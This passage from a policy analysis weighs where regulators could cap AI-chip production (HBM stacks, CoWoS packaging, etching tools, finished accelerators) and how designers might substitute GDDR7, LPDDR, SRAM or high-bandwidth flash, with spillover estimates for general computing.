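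HBM already packaged with a processor raises a similar problem, because it falls outside 3A090.c if the combined chip's main function is processing. BIS then relies on the rules for finished chips, which may not cover the product if the processor is slow enough. A bare stack can't use this exemption, because its own base die doesn't count as a processor. But a company could attach several stacks to a slow processor and sell the combination to a buyer who wants only the memory. This is another reason to count stacks at the memory maker.

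BIS requires a licence to ship HBM to China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and for companies based there that want to use it elsewhere. It normally refuses Chinese companies and approves foreign companies operating in China. Other buyers mostly need no licence. BIS thought that some HBM might end up in consumer electronics. A temporary licence, which it set to run until 31 December 2026, allows HBM to go to any country once it is inside a product that is not itself a restricted chip or computer.

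BIS also has a permanent exception for slower HBM. *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* applies to densities below 3.3, which on the figures above includes ordinary HBM2 but not HBM2E. The seller must be based in the United States or a listed allied country. It must sell directly to the company that designed the final chip and ship the memory straight to the packaging site.

If an American or allied company runs that site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the chips to the designer. Any other site has to return the finished chips to the memory seller, which counts the stacks inside before passing the chips on. If the count differs by more than 1% from the number shipped, the seller must stop dealing with that designer and that site until it has an explanation. If it finds none, it must report the difference to BIS within 60 days of discovering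 it. The finished chips must also generally stay below the accelerator thresholds.

A monitoring duty on HBM could copy most of this procedure, but inspectors would also have to count scrapped packages. TSMC claims packaging yields above 98%, so up to 2% of packages might fail with good memory inside them, and these failures alone could exceed the 1% tolerance.

BIS's 2026 amendments mostly concerned other things. None of the four main changes it lists in the November rule alters the density threshold. The new control on data centers exempts HBM, presumably because memory on its own can't run anything.

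A rule like this would directly regulate only the three HBM makers. Besides AI chips, it would affect supercomputer processors, some networking equipment and some programmable chips.

### The packaging step

Export lists cover items, but CoWoS is a service. The customer receives a finished chip, not a separate CoWoS product that could have a density or an entry number. A rule could name CoWoS, but TSMC could then rename it, and ASE and Amkor sell similar methods under their own names.

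A better definition could describe the interposer, for example by its size or wire spacing. This would cover competitors' versions, but also networking chips and server CPUs such as AMD's Venice. It would also have to account for the variety within CoWoS, since a definition that specified silicon would miss CoWoS-R.

The other approach is to define restricted packaging by what goes into the package. A rule could cover any package that joins a processor to memory above BIS's density threshold. Venice and Nvidia's Vera would be exempt because they use ordinary DRAM, even though they take up a growing share of CoWoS capacity. A packaging restriction would then be about as specific to AI as one on HBM. It would also give regulators a second count of HBM stacks, since the number that memory makers ship should match the number that packagers attach or scrap.

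BIS has used part of this approach in its foundry rule of January 2025. The rule concerns chip factories and OSATs, which are companies that package and test chips for others. When they export a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process, they must presume that it is a restricted data-center accelerator. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A chip designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorized", vouches for the chip's performance.
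- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation about the transistors.

Starting with exports in 2027, the second and third routes have a higher limit if the package contains no HBM. The limit is 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 onwards. The rule gives no figure for 2028, though BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue. HBM is therefore used as a sign of AI use in this rule, but a fairly minor one.

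A factory can easily estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. This usually overstates the count, so a factory with a borderline chip can count from the design file instead. If a package has several dies, the factory adds their counts.

Transistor count is a rough guide to what a chip is for. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, far above any of the limits, and most phone processors are below them. But Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, is also above them, with 92 billion. BIS deals with chips like this by accepting the word of designers on its approved list, whatever the transistor count, so the rule depends at least as much on who designed a chip as on what is in it.

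Designers from Taiwan and listed allied countries could count as authorized without applying to BIS if they gave the factory certain information to pass on. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end of this arrangement from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer must have applied for approval to count as authorized, and that status ends 180 days after the application.

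In November, BIS also cut the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade-press article, says the change was partly aimed at Chinese companies that order chips through shell companies elsewhere. It also describes concern for Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

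Some of the disruption reached ordinary products. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them against the new rule. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule affected chips for phones, cars and other consumer electronics. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM no longer overcame the presumption automatically.

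The delays arose because the rule treats every fairly modern logic chip as suspect until someone vouches for it. A packaging rule that started with packages containing HBM would not have covered a television chip.

### The production tools

The last option is to restrict the machines. BIS's rule of December 2024 covers two kinds of etching tool for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in an HBM stack. The first kind etches the holes. To be covered, it must be able to make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute and with less than 2% variation. The second removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the vias. BIS believes the first definition covers advanced packaging but not older processes.

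Full silicon interposers also have these vias, so a limit on the tools would affect HBM, CoWoS-S and other products that stack chips. Once a factory had the machine, regulators would have little control over which of these products it made.

EUV lithography machines are easier to control because ASML is their only maker, but phone processors and ordinary DRAM need them too, so a limit on them would also affect general computing. Limits on tools also take time to work, because they stop a factory from expanding but don't reduce what it already makes. A memory maker could also move its existing tools from other products to HBM.

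| Point of control | Who would answer to regulators | Number of sites | Other products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerator | Designers, sellers and data-center operators | Data centers worldwide | Supercomputers, the fastest gaming cards |
| HBM stack | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | A handful in East Asia | Supercomputers, some networking and programmable chips |
| Packaging, defined by the interposer | TSMC, ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Five TSMC plants in Taiwan, plus competitors' | The same, plus new server CPUs |
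| Packaging, defined by HBM | The same companies | The same plants | About the same as for the HBM stack |
| EUV machine | ASML and its customers | One supplier, and the factories it sells to | Phones, PCs, servers, ordinary DRAM |

### Proposals for a treaty

BIS can combine these definitions with control over who gets American technology. An international limit would need cooperation from the countries that host the factories. The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent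 of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

Under Article VI of the draft, monitoring of chip production would begin where companies fabricate HBM, well before there is a finished accelerator, and continue until the chip is in a monitored facility. The coalition could also cap the output of AI chips, but Article VI doesn't require this. The draft relies mainly on limits on training, and tracks production to keep new chips from ending up where inspectors can't see them.

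Enforcing the limit of 16 H100s would require much better accounting than BIS's. Sixteen H100s carry 1,280 GB of HBM, or about 36 of the stacks that Rubin uses. By Chan and colleagues' figures, AI chips need roughly 4 billion GB of HBM in 2026. BIS tolerates a 1% discrepancy on a single shipment, and 1% of the 2026 total would equip about 500,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to track individual stacks by serial number, or rely on finding the other parts of a hidden cluster.

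In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues expect it to have "relatively small spillover effects." This seems right for production inside the coalition. The same factories could keep making phone and PC processors, with some extra inspection. If the coalition capped AI chips, it would be limiting a finished product, so other users wouldn't have to compete for a smaller supply of parts. They might even find it easier to get advanced wafers.

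But Article VI also limits sales of advanced non-AI chips to countries outside the agreement, because a country that refused to join could try to build AI systems from powerful chips sold for other purposes. This could considerably affect general computing. Suppose that AI accelerators use 25 of every 100 advanced wafers, as estimated above for 2026, and that countries outside the coalition buy a tenth of the other 75. If the coalition halved its output of AI chips and stopped all these sales, non-AI users would lose access to 7.5 wafers and AI would lose 12.5. Non-AI users would therefore lose 0.6 units for each unit taken from AI, compared with 0.11 under a proportional cut in HBM.

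This example is probably near the pessimistic end. The coalition could approve most sales, and the factories could sell the 7.5 wafers to members instead, so the loss would fall on countries outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues also think an American and Chinese coalition could attract nearly all other countries, which would leave few outside buyers to harm. The spillover would be largest in the early years, or if a large country such as India stayed out. Its size would also depend on whether the limit applied to a complete phone or only to the processor sold separately.

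*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also starts from the concentration of suppliers, counting fewer than 20 factories necessary for AI chips. It suggests that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. For a treaty, it prefers tracking chips from production onward, because a country could build data centers in secret or spread a training run over several sites.

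*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and halting production at any factory where tracking isn't possible. If the halt were defined to cover only AI chips, other users would be spared, but closing a factory with the average mix of products would take about three wafers from them for each one taken from AI. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a complete halt unlikely, because there are few enough suppliers to monitor continuously.

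### Restricting inputs or finished chips

If the only aim were to spare general computing, a limit on finished accelerators would be the better choice. Its definition can exclude phones, PCs and ordinary servers, and it takes no HBM from a company that makes networking equipment, whereas a simple cap on HBM could leave that company with none.

The main argument for restricting inputs is that the restrictions would be easier to enforce, even though there are more items to count. Chan and colleagues' 16 million accelerators would need more than 100 million memory stacks of the size that Rubin uses. But the stacks come from three companies and go to a few packaging plants, where they are already counted for commercial reasons, while the finished chips go to many more owners. A stack is also hard to reuse once a packager has attached it, whereas an accelerator can be resold or used remotely from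 another country.

Controlling inputs also lets regulators act earlier. A regulator who finds an unlicensed shipment of HBM can act about two months before the memory becomes part of a working accelerator, whereas with finished chips the first evidence may be a data center that is already running.

Definitions of finished chips also need updating more often. BIS set its first performance thresholds in October 2022, changed them a year later, and changed the licensing policy again in January 2026. Some of these changes reflected shifts in policy toward China, but designers can also adjust a chip until it falls below a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. Designing useful HBM with a memory bandwidth density below 2 GB/s per square millimeter is much harder.

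A government could set the limit on finished chips and enforce it through the memory supply. Each designer would register its products, and memory makers could sell HBM only for registered designs. Designs above a TPP threshold would count toward the cap. Supercomputer processors might need a separate quota, since many are the same chips that AI companies buy, but networking and programmable chips could receive HBM without a limit. Most of this procedure already exists in BIS's exception for slower HBM. The exception requires direct sales to the designer, along with either written confirmation from the packaging site or a count of the stacks in the returned chips.

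This would avoid the main fault of a simple cap on HBM, which is that the highest bidder gets what is left. It would also affect far fewer innocent companies than the foundry rule, because a designer that uses no HBM would never have to register. But it would create a new way to cheat, since a company could register a networking chip, receive the memory, and put it on an accelerator instead. The packager would see the difference, so the system would need honest packagers or inspectors in their plants.

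A limit on HBM would also miss accelerators that don't use it. Some use GDDR, and others rely on SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor die. BIS's TPP thresholds can cover both, because TPP doesn't depend on the type of memory. If designers responded to the limit by changing memory, regulators would have to go back to finding and counting the finished chips.

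## Replacing HBM with other memory

If HBM became scarce, designers could attach another type of memory to their processors. Slower memory greatly reduces performance in decode, but much less in prefill and training.

### How memory limits decode

In each decode step, the chip reads the model's weights and the conversation's cache, then produces one token. This sets a simple limit:

steps per second ≤ B ÷ D

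Here B is the memory bandwidth and D is the number of bytes the chip reads per step. At four bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes 35 GB, and the cache for a conversation of about 15,000 tokens adds 5 GB, so the chip reads 40 GB per step. A chip with 8 TB per second of bandwidth, like Nvidia's B300, can do at most 200 steps per second. At 2 TB per second, which 16 GDDR7 chips could supply, the limit is 50. At 0.5 TB per second, slightly less than Intel reportedly plans for an upcoming LPDDR accelerator, the limit is 12.5.

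Most people read more slowly than 12.5 tokens per second, so that speed could be enough for a chatbot. But a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would need 13 minutes instead of 50 seconds, and a coding agent might do this dozens of times in one task.

Batching raises the total output of both chips but doesn't change the ratio between them. If W is the size of the weights, K the cache of one conversation and n the number of conversations, each step reads D = W + nK. With eight conversations, D rises from 40 to 75 GB. The 8 TB/s chip then does 107 steps per second and produces eight tokens in each, or about 850 tokens per second. The 0.5 TB/s chip does 6.7 steps per second and produces 53 tokens per second. Both chips produce over four times as much as before, and the 8 TB/s chip is still 16 times as fast. As n grows, the caches make up nearly all of the data read and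 the total approaches B ÷ K, which is 1,600 tokens per second for the fast chip and 100 for the slow one.

Short conversations are an exception because their caches are so small that an operator can keep adding users until arithmetic becomes the limit. Slow memory then reduces output only slightly, although each user waits longer. But reaching that limit gets harder with each generation of processors. Patel and Singh point out that Nvidia's H100 has more bandwidth than its predecessor but needs more operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so bandwidth limits a larger share of decode.

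An operator can also split a model over several chips and add up their bandwidths. Sixteen chips with 0.5 TB per second each provide 8 TB per second in total. However, the chips must exchange results, which takes time. In the usual way of splitting Llama 3 70B, they do this twice for each of its 80 layers, or 160 times per step. At 200 steps per second, a step takes 5 milliseconds. If each exchange adds 10 microseconds, the step takes 6.6 milliseconds and the speed falls to about 150 steps per second. This slowdown is tolerable, but the operator has to buy 16 processors instead of one with HBM.

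### Why prefill and training suffer less

Arithmetic intensity rises with the number of tokens the chip processes together. With four-bit weights, each token adds about four operations per byte of weights, so a prompt of T tokens gives an intensity of roughly 4T. A prompt of about 600 tokens therefore reaches Rubin's threshold of 2,300 operations per byte, and longer prompts keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

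In 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill that uses GDDR7 instead of HBM. Glenn K. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* gives the chip's peak as 30 petaflops with four-bit numbers. If its memory delivered 2 TB per second, the threshold would be 15,000 operations per byte, or a prompt of 3,750 tokens, which is about ten pages of text. Agents often work with far longer prompts.

Mixture-of-experts models need longer prompts than this because they divide many of their weights into "experts" and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, according to Ma and Patterson. If each token used eight of the 256, an expert would see one token in 32, and the same chip would need about 120,000 tokens at a time to be limited by arithmetic. An operator could reach that number by processing several users' prompts together.

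Training works on thousands of tokens at once, so the same reasoning applies. The main difficulty is capacity. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 GB for 70 billion weights. Nine chips with 128 GB of GDDR7 each could hold that, but training would also need memory for intermediate results and fast links between the chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to move off HBM because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, which it writes in decode. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a shortage of HBM would still slow part of their training.

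### Speed, energy and cost

The table extends Ma and Patterson's rough comparison of memory types. Energy per bit, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), is a memory's power divided by the number of bits it delivers per second. The GDDR7 row uses the chip described in the section on export rules, with a capacity of 3 GB.

| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Units needed to match one HBM4 stack | Seconds to read it all once |
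|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| GDDR7 chip | 3 | 128 | no comparable figure | 13 | 0.02 |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 | 51 | 7 | 32 | 0.3 |
| DDR5 module | 64 | 51 | 29 | 32 | 1.3 |
| High-bandwidth flash stack | 512 | 1,638 (reading only) | under 6 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the shortest possible decode step when the memory is full of data the chip needs for every token. With LPDDR5 or flash, the chip could then run only about three steps per second. Their large capacity is therefore most useful for data the chip reads less often, such as experts that few tokens use.

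Thirty-two LPDDR5 modules match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack, but they hold 512 GB instead of 48 GB and draw 96 watts instead of 40. They would cost less than the stack only if LPDDR5's price per gigabyte were below about 9% of HBM4's. For a designer who wants capacity and can accept lower bandwidth, LPDDR5 is the better choice if it costs any less per gigabyte than HBM4.

Before 2026, ordinary memory was getting cheaper relative to HBM. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, an older server memory, fell 46% from its 2022 level. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to resume in the long run. A cap on HBM would widen the price gap further.

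### GDDR7 for prefill

GDDR7 chips are fast for their size, but connecting enough of them to a processor is difficult because each chip needs its own wiring across the circuit board and its own stretch of the processor's edge. Matching Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 TB per second would take 172 GDDR7 chips, many times more than designers put around one processor.

Nvidia avoided this problem by designing Rubin CPX only for prefill. The CPX would read the prompt and build the key-value cache, then pass the cache to an ordinary Rubin with HBM, which would write the answer. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, called the chip "a game changer for inference" and argued that splitting the two phases needs specialised hardware to get the full benefit. Nvidia planned to release the CPX at the end of 2026, with 128 GB of GDDR7 on each chip.

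That version seems unlikely to appear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from the March keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. In September, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Nvidia had revived the project with HBM4 and planned to start production in early 2027. 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, gives the memory as 168 GB per chip, while Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) gives 288 GB. The lower figure is probably right, since 李 also gives a total of about 1.34 TB for a tray of eight. Nvidia hasn't confirmed any of this.

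If Kuo is right, Nvidia has gone back to HBM, during an HBM shortage, for the chip that could most easily do without it. That is fairly strong evidence that designers prefer HBM even for prefill when they can get it. It is weaker evidence of what they would do under a cap, when they might not be able to get it. Nvidia has presumably already done much of the design work for the GDDR7 version.

Such a chip could offset a good part of a cap. According to 李, Kuo estimates that reading prompts and building caches is over half of the work of serving models, and that Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin. With the GDDR7 version, half of the accelerators in a data center that followed this advice would have no HBM. An operator with many long prompts could lose half of its HBM and keep most of its output. It would still need HBM for decode, so losing more would reduce its output much more sharply.

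### LPDDR for cheap capacity

LPDDR is slow, but a designer can fit a lot of it on a card without HBM's stacking and packaging. Qualcomm (2025) announced the AI200 and AI250, accelerators that use it. An AI200 card has 768 GB, and Qualcomm claims that a full rack has 43 TB and can run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. At four bits each, those parameters would take up 5 TB, so they would fit, but that doesn't show how fast the rack would run them.

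Nobody outside the company seems to have measured it. Spheron, which rents out GPUs and so isn't neutral, wrote in a comparison from July 2026 or earlier that neither chip had shipped, that Qualcomm had published no arithmetic speed for either, and that no third party had tested them. The Saudi company Humain installed Qualcomm accelerators, but Tom's Hardware reports that these were 1,024 AI100s, a 2019 design with at most 128 GB of memory.

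Intel's Crescent Island is at a similar stage. Digital Citizen's *Intel Crescent Island AI GPU Packs 32 Xe3P Cores* describes an air-cooled accelerator with up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, and Intel aims to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. Intel gave no speeds when it presented the chip at the Computex trade fair, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026). TechSpot expects general availability in 2027 and reports a leaked bandwidth of 684 GB per second. The same leak gives a 640-bit connection at 10.7 gigabits per second per pin, which works out to 856 GB per second, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. In the 40 GB example, the chip could do about 17 steps per second at the lower bandwidth and 21 at the higher, while Nvidia's H200, from 2024, could do about 120.

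A company could still use such a card for work that doesn't need fast answers, such as summarising documents overnight, or for small models, which require reading far less than 40 GB per step. But the evidence that AI can manage without HBM by using the LPDDR accelerators of 2026 consists mostly of specifications.

### SRAM and the shortage of space

SRAM is the fastest substitute, but it holds very little. Nvidia's LP30, a decode chip based on technology licensed from the startup Groq, has 512 MB of SRAM. Storing the 40 GB from the decode example would take 79 of these chips.

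This is the only substitute that Nvidia has put into full production. In August 2026 the company announced that it was making racks called Groq 3 LPX, each with up to 256 LP30s, and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt them. A full rack has about 131 GB of SRAM, less than half the memory of one Rubin. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the system generated 3,400 tokens per second running Google's open model Gemma 4 31B with 100,000-token prompts. If the weights took up 8 bits each and every token needed a full pass through the model, the system was reading at least 105 TB per second, nearly five times Rubin's bandwidth. Nvidia published the result, but it comes from an outside benchmark, which the LPDDR chips lack.

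LPX doesn't show that decode can do without HBM, however, because Nvidia designed it to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which read the prompts and share the calculation of every layer. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) correctly calls the new chip "HBM-free", but the system Nvidia sells around it contains plenty of HBM.

Groq and another startup, Cerebras, had earlier tried to rely on SRAM alone. Groq used reticle-sized chips, and Cerebras made each processor from a whole wafer. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew this memory and that both companies later had to add external DRAM. Both authors work at Google, whose own accelerators use HBM, but the arithmetic supports their account.

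About 60 reticle-sized dies fit on a 12-inch wafer. If the LP30 is that large, storing 40 GB in SRAM takes more than one wafer, even with no defective dies, whereas a B300 holds the same data in the HBM beside its two dies. Moving 1% of AI's HBM demand for 2026 to LP30s would take 78 million dies from 1.3 million wafers, or 30% of the world's yearly output of 3–5 nm logic. Operators wouldn't have to replace every gigabyte, because SRAM is fast enough to serve many users from one copy of the weights. Still, SRAM could replace HBM in only a small part of the market before phone and PC makers ran short of wafers.

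### Flash and other stacks

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is built like HBM but contains flash, the memory that stores files on phones and laptops. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the effort. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on how GPUs could use such memory, projects 8 to 16 times HBM's capacity per stack at about the same read speed, 1.6 TB per second. That would be close to ideal for a model's weights, which an operator writes once and reads for every token.

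*SlipStream* (2026), which studies HBF in GPU systems, estimates that HBF's write bandwidth would be 100 to 1,000 times lower than HBM's, or roughly 1.6 to 16 GB per second for one stack. At that rate, storing the 43 GB cache of a long Llama 3 70B conversation would take one stack between 3 and 27 seconds, compared with about 0.03 seconds for an HBM4 stack. Constant rewriting would also wear out the flash. HBF delivers data in blocks of about 4,096 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for HBM, so a chip that needed only 256 bytes from a block would waste 94% of the bandwidth.

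*SlipStream* therefore uses HBF only for weights and keeps the cache in HBM. With the weights of Llama 3 70B in flash, a Rubin's HBM would have room for six long conversations instead of three. HBF could nearly halve the HBM needed per conversation for this model, but it couldn't replace HBM altogether. HBF's power draw is also uncertain. Ma and Patterson allow for up to twice the power of an HBM4 stack, and *SlipStream* allows for up to four times the power of HBM with equal bandwidth.

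High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is still mostly at the research stage. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) identifies only one earlier study that had shown a benefit, which used HBF as read-only extra memory for one way of serving models. *SlipStream* (November 2026) still describes HBF as a proposal from memory vendors.

Rule drafters should still plan for HBF. The American export entry on HBM covers DRAM, and HBF isn't DRAM, so a cap that copied the entry would not cover it, even though its bandwidth density would be far above the limit. A packaging rule based on the presence of an interposer would still apply, because designers would mount HBF beside the processor as they do HBM.

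Ma and Patterson also discuss stacking memory directly on logic. One version puts processing circuits into the base die of an HBM stack, so a count of stacks would include it. Another uses custom DRAM with an even wider connection. It is hard to cool because the layers leave less surface for heat to escape. A cap that counted only separate HBM stacks could miss this second version too.

### Where the demand would go

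All of these substitutes use something that general computing needs. Graphics cards use GDDR, phones and thin laptops use LPDDR, nearly every device uses flash, and SRAM takes up leading-edge logic capacity. HBM's exclusivity to AI protects other users only while AI companies keep wanting HBM. The better a substitute works, the less a cap slows AI and the more AI companies compete with everyone else for ordinary parts.

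A million of the original Rubin CPX chips would have used 128 million GB of GDDR7, enough for eight million gaming cards with 16 GB each.

The possible shift to LPDDR is much larger. Parameter reports an estimate that Nvidia will need 6.04 billion GB of LPDDR in 2027, about 36% of global supply, which implies a total supply of about 16.8 billion GB. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia Rubin platform to drive LPDDR demand past Apple and Samsung* attributes the estimate to Citrini Research, an American firm. The same estimate puts demand at 2.97 billion GB for iPhones and 2.72 billion GB for Samsung's phones, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin could put new pressure on smartphone memory supply in 2027*.

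These forecasts are rough. Citrini puts Nvidia's 2026 demand at 3.1 billion GB, while Saleem cites a note from the investment bank KeyBanc that compares that year's Vera Rubin systems to 100–150 million smartphones. At 12 GB per phone, that would be 1.2 to 1.8 billion GB.

Suppose a cap halves the HBM available to AI and designers keep the usual 240 GB per chip. About 8 million of the 16 million accelerators expected for 2026 could not be built. If AI companies replaced each one with an AI200 card, they would need 6.1 billion GB of LPDDR, which is 37% of the 2027 supply and more than all of Apple's and Samsung's phones are expected to use.

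The net increase would be smaller, because systems with HBM accelerators also use LPDDR. It is the main memory of the Vera CPUs in Nvidia's racks. DIGITIMES reports up to 1.5 TB per Vera and over 50 TB per rack, or about 750 GB for each of the rack's 72 Rubins. That is more than twice the HBM on a Rubin and nearly as much memory as an AI200 has. According to DRAMeXchange, Nvidia has since decided to halve the capacity of these modules, which leaves about 375 GB per Rubin. If every accelerator prevented by the cap would have come with that much, the cap would save 3 billion GB of LPDDR and the net increase would be 3.1 billion GB, still slightly more than all iPhones use. But many accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, don't come with a Vera, so the net increase would be between 3.1 and 6.1 billion GB.

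For each gigabyte of HBM that the cap took from AI, AI companies would therefore demand another 1.6 to 3.2 GB of LPDDR. Under a proportional cut, other users would directly lose only 0.11 GB of HBM for each gigabyte that AI loses, so substitution could easily affect them more than the direct loss of HBM.

Two things could make the shift smaller. First, one AI200 wouldn't match one Rubin, so AI companies might decide the cards weren't worth buying, although those that did buy them would need more than one to replace each Rubin. Second, a cap on HBM would free DRAM wafers, which memory makers could use for LPDDR after some months of conversion. That could cover much or even all of the extra demand.

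There is currently no spare LPDDR to absorb such a shift. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that the three big makers' early plans for 2027 would meet only about 60% of Nvidia's needs. Phone makers already compete with Nvidia for the same memory, and DIGITIMES finds that suppliers are giving AI customers priority.

### Signs that substitution has begun

So far, designers short of HBM have mainly tried to use less of it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relays a report from The Information that Nvidia was testing versions of its next accelerator with 192 or 256 GB of HBM. Nvidia had shown the chip with 1 TB, though that version may have had twice as many processor dies. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, describes a move from stacks of twelve dies to stacks of eight. Tom's Hardware also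 cites a report that the three HBM makers had sold all their HBM through 2027. Even with supply that tight, the reported designs still used HBM, but less of it, and designers would probably respond the same way to a moderate cap.

Rising LPDDR sales to AI companies wouldn't by themselves show that LPDDR is replacing HBM. TrendForce's *AI Servers Absorbing LPDRAM Capacity, Signaling Tight Supply as the New Norm* suggests that AI servers could overtake smartphones as the largest users of LPDDR, but most of that memory would serve CPUs in racks that also contain large amounts of HBM. The useful measure is the gigabytes of GDDR and LPDDR on the accelerators themselves, compared with HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all three kinds, so a monitoring duty on HBM could cover the other two at little extra cost. The count would be incomplete unless Chinese LPDDR makers also had to report.

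Product news would give an earlier warning. If large cloud companies reordered AI200 or Crescent Island cards after testing them, that would show that LPDDR is good enough for at least some serving. A return of the GDDR7 version of Rubin CPX would show that prefill was moving off HBM, and LPX racks running large models without Rubins beside them would show the same for decode. None of this had happened by the autumn of 2026. If it happened after a regulator imposed a cap, extending the cap to GDDR or LPDDR would hit the gaming cards and phones that the policy was meant to spare.

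## Replacing CoWoS with other packaging

An accelerator with HBM needs a way to connect the memory to the processor, but it doesn't have to be CoWoS. Intel, Samsung and several packaging companies offer other methods, and most of them reduce performance far less than replacing HBM does.

### Many short wires

The 2,048 data pins of an HBM4 stack have to connect to the processor along an edge roughly 11 mm long. TSMC says the wires in CoWoS-R's polymer layers can be as little as 4 micrometres apart, centre to centre, so one layer has room for about 2,750 wires along that edge. A silicon interposer, as in CoWoS-S, has wires less than 1 micrometre apart, according to SemiWiki, so one layer has room for more than 11,000. Designers also need room for power and for the grounded wires that shield the signals, so they use several layers in either case. The wires are only a few millimetres long, which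 keeps the energy per bit low.

The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* cites The Register's observation that practically every chip with HBM relies on an interposer or silicon bridges like those in CoWoS-L.

CoWoS-L allows larger packages than CoWoS-S. It has silicon's dense wiring only in its bridges, and a polymer layer carries the longer connections. According to *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* in Tom's Hardware, Google moved to CoWoS-L with its seventh-generation TPU. Silicon, polymer and substrate expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package and allegedly caused Nvidia's early yield losses with Blackwell.

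HBM may not always need wiring this dense. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by the chip company Marvell that changes the stack's base die. The new die provides the same bandwidth by sending data over 1,024 connections at 32 gigabits per second each, instead of 2,048 at 16. Marvell's example uses an organic interposer like that of CoWoS-R. If memory makers adopt such designs, more packaging companies could connect HBM to a processor.

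### Why packaging lines are easier to build than chip factories

The wires in a silicon interposer are tens of times as wide as the finest features on a leading-edge die, so older lithography machines can print them. TSMC began making CoWoS in volume in 2012, years before any chipmaker used EUV in production. GlobalFoundries, which has agreed to make interposers for TSMC, no longer develops leading-edge processes.

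TrendForce reports that an EUV machine costs over $150 million and that CoWoS lines, which don't need one, take less investment per unit of capacity. CoWoS lines need other equipment, such as wet benches and spin processors to clean and etch wafers, and machines to make vias and attach dies. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports waits of at least seven to nine months for equipment.

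Chipmakers can also put packaging lines in factories built for other products. TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan from Innolux, and TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cites a report that small-scale CoWoS production would start there by the end of 2025. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* forecasts that the site will pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. That would be more than all of TSMC's CoWoS lines packaged per month at the end of 2024.

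New buildings can take much longer. Intel broke ground on a packaging plant in Penang, Malaysia, in late 2021, and its first phase started only in late 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾檳城先進封裝廠啟動 兩年擬投27億美元裝機*. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation there in 2027 and 2028.

### How fast TSMC has expanded

The figures below are outside estimates.

| Year | CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC | Basis |
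|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 106,000–140,000 | Tom's Hardware; TrendForce |
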